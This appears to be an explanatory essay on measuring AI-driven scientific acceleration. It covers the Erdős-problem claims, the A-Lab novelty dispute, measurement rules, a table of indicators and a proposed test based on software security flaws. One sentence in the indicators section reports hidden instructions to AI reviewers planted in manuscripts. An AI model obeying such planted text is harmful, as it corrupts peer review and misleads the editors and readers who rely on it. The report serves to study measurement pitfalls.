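In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about, and his site lists a problem as "open" only to mean that he hasn't seen a solution. Within days the post disappeared and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*).

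The work behind the post was useful. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia, thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open, so he asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found solutions to nine more. A month later, OpenAI's *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) defined the site's "open" label more carefully, as meaning roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution without success. On October 31, 685 of the 1,105 problems were labeled open.

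A chart of Bloom's labels would have shown a surge in the following months. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that by February 2026 AI had helped move about 100 problems to the "solved" column, mostly by searching the literature. In at least two cases, a language model had produced an original proof with little human input. All of this was real help, but only the original proofs were new mathematics that AI produced largely by itself.

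The same confusion can distort a success rate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading Google DeepMind's screening of the Erdős list as 13 successes in 700 attempts, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

Even people who look for old solutions miss some. The First Proof team tested its first set of problems on language models to check that the answers weren't already in the training data. Soon after the team published the problems, someone found a partial proof of one in an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, the mathematician who had contributed that problem. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, dropped one entry on a second review because the answer was already in the literature. Anyone counting discoveries should therefore search for earlier solutions both before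 counting a result and some months later.

### Were the A-Lab's materials new?

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, in which robots mix and heat powders and AI plans the experiments and interprets the results. The original version, published in *Nature* on November 29, 2023, reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Software used each powder's X-ray pattern, which shows which crystals the powder contains, to determine whether the attempt had worked.

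Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised serious doubts soon after publication. Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the project, replied in December with more data. According to Chemistry World (2024), he said that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and that a person could analyse the samples better. Palgrave then joined chemists at Princeton for a full analysis. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials.

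Their main objection concerns the arrangement of atoms. Two elements in a crystal can occupy fixed, separate positions (ordered) or share the same positions at random (disordered). The A-Lab took its targets from a database of calculated structures that contains only ordered crystals, so a compound that chemists already knew in its disordered form could seem new. Leeman and colleagues think this explains two-thirds of the claimed successes. X-ray measurements can't always distinguish the two forms, so a good match with the ordered form doesn't prove that the laboratory made that form.

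Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) published *Author Correction* on January 19, 2026, almost 26 months after the paper. They explain that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data, then rechecked the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and found the results for four inconclusive.

The correction gives better evidence that the robots can make the target compounds than that those compounds are new. The corrected paper counts an attempt as a success if it yields either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, so a confirmed success can still be a material that chemists already knew. The correction doesn't state how many of the materials are new to science. The A-Lab's contribution to the growth of discoveries is therefore unknown and may be zero, although the laboratory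 made 36 target compounds in 17 days.

The summary line on the corrected paper's page still mentions the old figure of 41 novel compounds, and *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review from February 2026, repeats it.

Counting materials is difficult even with perfect X-ray data. Table salt and potassium chloride, for example, can mix in any proportion. A laboratory that counted every mixture in steps of 1% as a new material would get 99 discoveries from these two compounds. Leeman and colleagues therefore ask anyone who claims a new material to explain how it differs from known ones, and to rule out every known material that could have formed from the same ingredients.

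### Eight rules for an early measurement

Checks on data, novelty and labels catch bad results one at a time. Measuring growth also requires deciding what to count and what to compare it with, and people should decide both before they see any data.

1. Choose one rung of the ladder and make claims about that rung only. Weil's post presented better literature search as new mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, make the general point that showing what an AI system can do, or that it makes papers cheaper, doesn't establish that science is progressing faster.

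2. Fix the list, the baseline and the end date in advance. In August 2026 the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted at least a million proved conjectures and solved problems by the end of the year, in a comment that METR calls an extreme view. The forecast has a number and a date but no list, so somebody could meet it by generating a million easy conjectures. Problems that people solve should stay on the record, as they do in *OpenFrontiers*, which moves them to a separate set and doesn't reuse their numbers.

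3. Count every result once, whoever finds it, and ignore announcements. In the disclosure study of mathematics papers, Jin and colleagues list a conjecture from 1979 that a paper disproved with the help of five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Adding up the three companies' successes would count it three times. Lists overlap too, since Problem 44 on Ben Green's list is also Erdős problem 1202.

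4. Record spending and the number of attempts. If AI solves 5% of 1,000 problems one year and 5% of 4,000 the next, the number of solutions quadruples although AI hasn't improved. The unit of an attempt also needs a definition. The A-Lab made 63% of its targets, but only 30% of its 353 recipes worked.

5. Choose a comparison field that AI should affect less, and choose it before looking at the results. While mathematics listings grew by 33.5% in the first eight months of 2026, Nee and colleagues found growth of 31.1% in mathematical physics and 2.6% in experimental nuclear physics, and a fall of 8.6% in electrical engineering. Depending on which of these serves as the comparison, the excess in mathematics is 2%, 30% or 46%.

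6. Have experts check a random sample. During the first round of First Proof, Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said that AI came up with a confident solution 90% of the time. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto looked at many of the proofs in circulation and found them largely wrong. Experts can't check everything, but a sample goes a long way. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen results hold up, the share in the whole set is probably between 71% and 87%.

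7. Publish the failures. The MIT paper's clean results should have aroused suspicion, and a project that reports only its successes gives readers no way to notice a falling success rate. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who set groups of AI agents to work on several fields of science, ask for reports of failures that include the model and the date.

8. Repeat the measurement on a schedule. In February 2026 Howlett wrote that AI was nowhere near solving major open problems in mathematics. In July Alpöge and Claude found their counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A verdict from February would have been out of date within six months.

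The sixth rule takes the most time to follow. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that the two of them would need months to review what their agents produced in a few weeks. They also cite Google's survey of scientists, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The sample should have its own budget from the start, because researchers under pressure are likely to drop checking first.

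### Which indicators move first?

The indicators that move earliest are also mostly the easiest to inflate. The table compares seven candidates, including some that nobody publishes regularly yet.

| Indicator | What it measures | How early it moves | How easily people can game it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures of AI use | Use that researchers admit to | Within weeks of a better model | Easily, since a disclosure takes one sentence | When researchers become more or less open |
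| Preprint counts | Volume of papers | Within months | Easily, by splitting papers or posting weak ones | When servers change their rules, and for judging value |
| Fixed problem lists | Number of discoveries | As soon as AI can solve some entries | With difficulty, if the list is closed and experts check the solutions | Short lists are noisy, and every list runs out |
| Record-keeping benchmarks | Best known method for a task | Irregularly, when someone beats the record | With some effort, by exploiting the wording of the rules | When companies keep better methods secret |
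| Time from idea to tested result | Speed of whole projects | After the first projects finish | With some effort, by choosing easy projects or dating the idea late | When slow projects drop out of the data |
| Trial entries | Drug candidates that reach human testing | One to several years after the research | With some effort, by entering weak candidates | When trial capacity is full or the label "AI-discovered" changes |
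| Company automation indices | Share of a company's work that AI does | Monthly, if the company publishes | Easily, because the company chooses the tasks and the rater | When people read a share of work as a speed |

No single indicator is both early and hard to game, so it makes sense to pair a fast one with a strict one. Preprint counts can show within months that something has changed in a field. A closed list of questions, with answers checked by experts, can then show whether the change includes discoveries. If the number of papers doubles but the number of confirmed answers doesn't rise, the extra papers probably contain few answers to the listed questions, though they could answer others.

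Strict indicators also need supervision. In the contest to train an image-recognition model on the CIFAR-10 dataset as fast as possible, someone has claimed a time of 1.828 seconds, but the organisers haven't accepted it, and METR notes concerns that it exploits the rules. Journal acceptance is also a weaker check than it was, because some reviewers now use AI. Wang and colleagues report that researchers have found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in public manuscripts. In controlled studies, changes that added no scientific evidence also shifted reviewers' judgements.

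Researchers should measure the time from idea to tested result more often, because it includes the slow steps as well as the fast ones. But this measure can show a speedup that never happened. Suppose a laboratory starts ten projects on the same day. Five take six months and five take 18. After a year, only the short projects have finished, and their average is six months. The true average for all ten is 12 months, so comparing the early figure with complete records from earlier years would make research look twice as fast. To avoid this, researchers should follow every project that started in a given period and record how long it takes for half of them to finish.

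### A two-year test in software security

Software security is a good field for a first test outside mathematics because public records of flaws already exist, experts can confirm a flaw in days, and results reach users quickly. The test could run from January 1, 2027 to December 31, 2028. The verdict would come in April 2029, to leave time to confirm the last reports.

The organisers would count confirmed flaws in OpenSSL, cURL and Firefox as discoveries. They would count each flaw once, whether a person or an AI system found it, on the day somebody reported it. Microsoft's records wouldn't work because, as METR points out, their dates show when the company fixed and disclosed a flaw.

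The baseline would be the second half of 2026. At the 2026 pace in METR's figures, the three programs would have about 720 new flaws a year, or 360 per half-year. The baseline deliberately includes the 2026 surge, because that jump is already known and the test is meant to measure whether the count keeps growing.

The table shows what four kinds of growth would look like. It is based on an assumed old growth rate of 15% a year, which the organisers would replace with a figure from the projects' own records before the start. If flaws turned up independently, the count in a half-year with 360 expected flaws would typically differ from 360 by about 19. Reports tend to come in batches, so the ranges allow for twice that variation, plus the uncertainty in the baseline.

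| Path | First half of 2027 | Second half of 2027 | First half of 2028 | Second half of 2028 | 95% range for the last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 509 | 720 | 1,018 | 1,440 | 1,140–1,810 |
| Doubling every two years | 428 | 509 | 605 | 720 | 560–930 |
| Ordinary growth, 15% a year | 386 | 414 | 444 | 476 | 360–630 |
| Plateau | 360 | 360 | 360 | 360 | 270–480 |

A final count above 1,140 would support doubling every year if growth was about equally fast in both years. If the count doubled in 2027 and then grew by less than about 40% in 2028, the slowdown would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the organisers should report it. A count near 450 would rule out both fast paths but fit either ordinary growth or a plateau. The test is much better at checking for yearly doubling than for slower growth, because even with all five half-years it would distinguish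 15% growth from a plateau only about 60% of the time.

Firefox accounts for about 80% of the baseline, so one change in how its developers report flaws could decide the outcome. The organisers should conclude that growth is fast only if the combined count for the other two programs also at least doubles over the two years.

Every six months, two security engineers would check 100 randomly chosen reports without knowing who or what had found the flaws. They would decide whether each flaw was real, new and correctly rated. If the count doubled from 360 to 720 while the share that passed fell from 90% to 60%, the number of sound discoveries would rise by only 33%, from 324 to 432. The organisers would also report serious flaws separately, because a large increase in trivial ones could hide a lack of growth in the rest.

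To separate better AI from higher spending, the organisers would spend the same amount every half-year, say $20,000, on searching newly written code with the best public model. They would publish every run, including those that found nothing. If the public count quadruples while these searches find about as many flaws per thousand lines as before, the growth probably comes from people searching more. Using new code avoids flaws already described in the model's training data. But if programmers let AI write more of that code, its quality may change, and the organisers would have to report this alongside the results.

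The chess program Stockfish could serve as the comparison, because AI had contributed almost nothing to it by August 2026. At its usual pace, it would gain about 100 Elo points over the two years. If it gained 200, something might be speeding up software work in general, and the count of flaws alone wouldn't be enough to identify the cause. The comparison is imperfect because AI might start to improve Stockfish too.

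A plateau would be the hardest result to interpret, because the count could level off for lack of flaws even while AI kept improving. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake, and their method works here too. Two teams search the same code separately. If one finds a flaws, the other finds b, and m appear on both lists, the total number is roughly

total = a · b / m

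If one team lists 60 flaws, the other lists 50, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 150. The teams have found 90 of them, so about 60 remain. If a second search a year later yields 40 and 35 new flaws, with 28 on both lists, the estimate is 50. The teams have found 47 of those, so only about 3 remain and a falling count would not be surprising. The two teams should use different AI models, because models with the same blind spots would find the same flaws and make the code look almost free of them.
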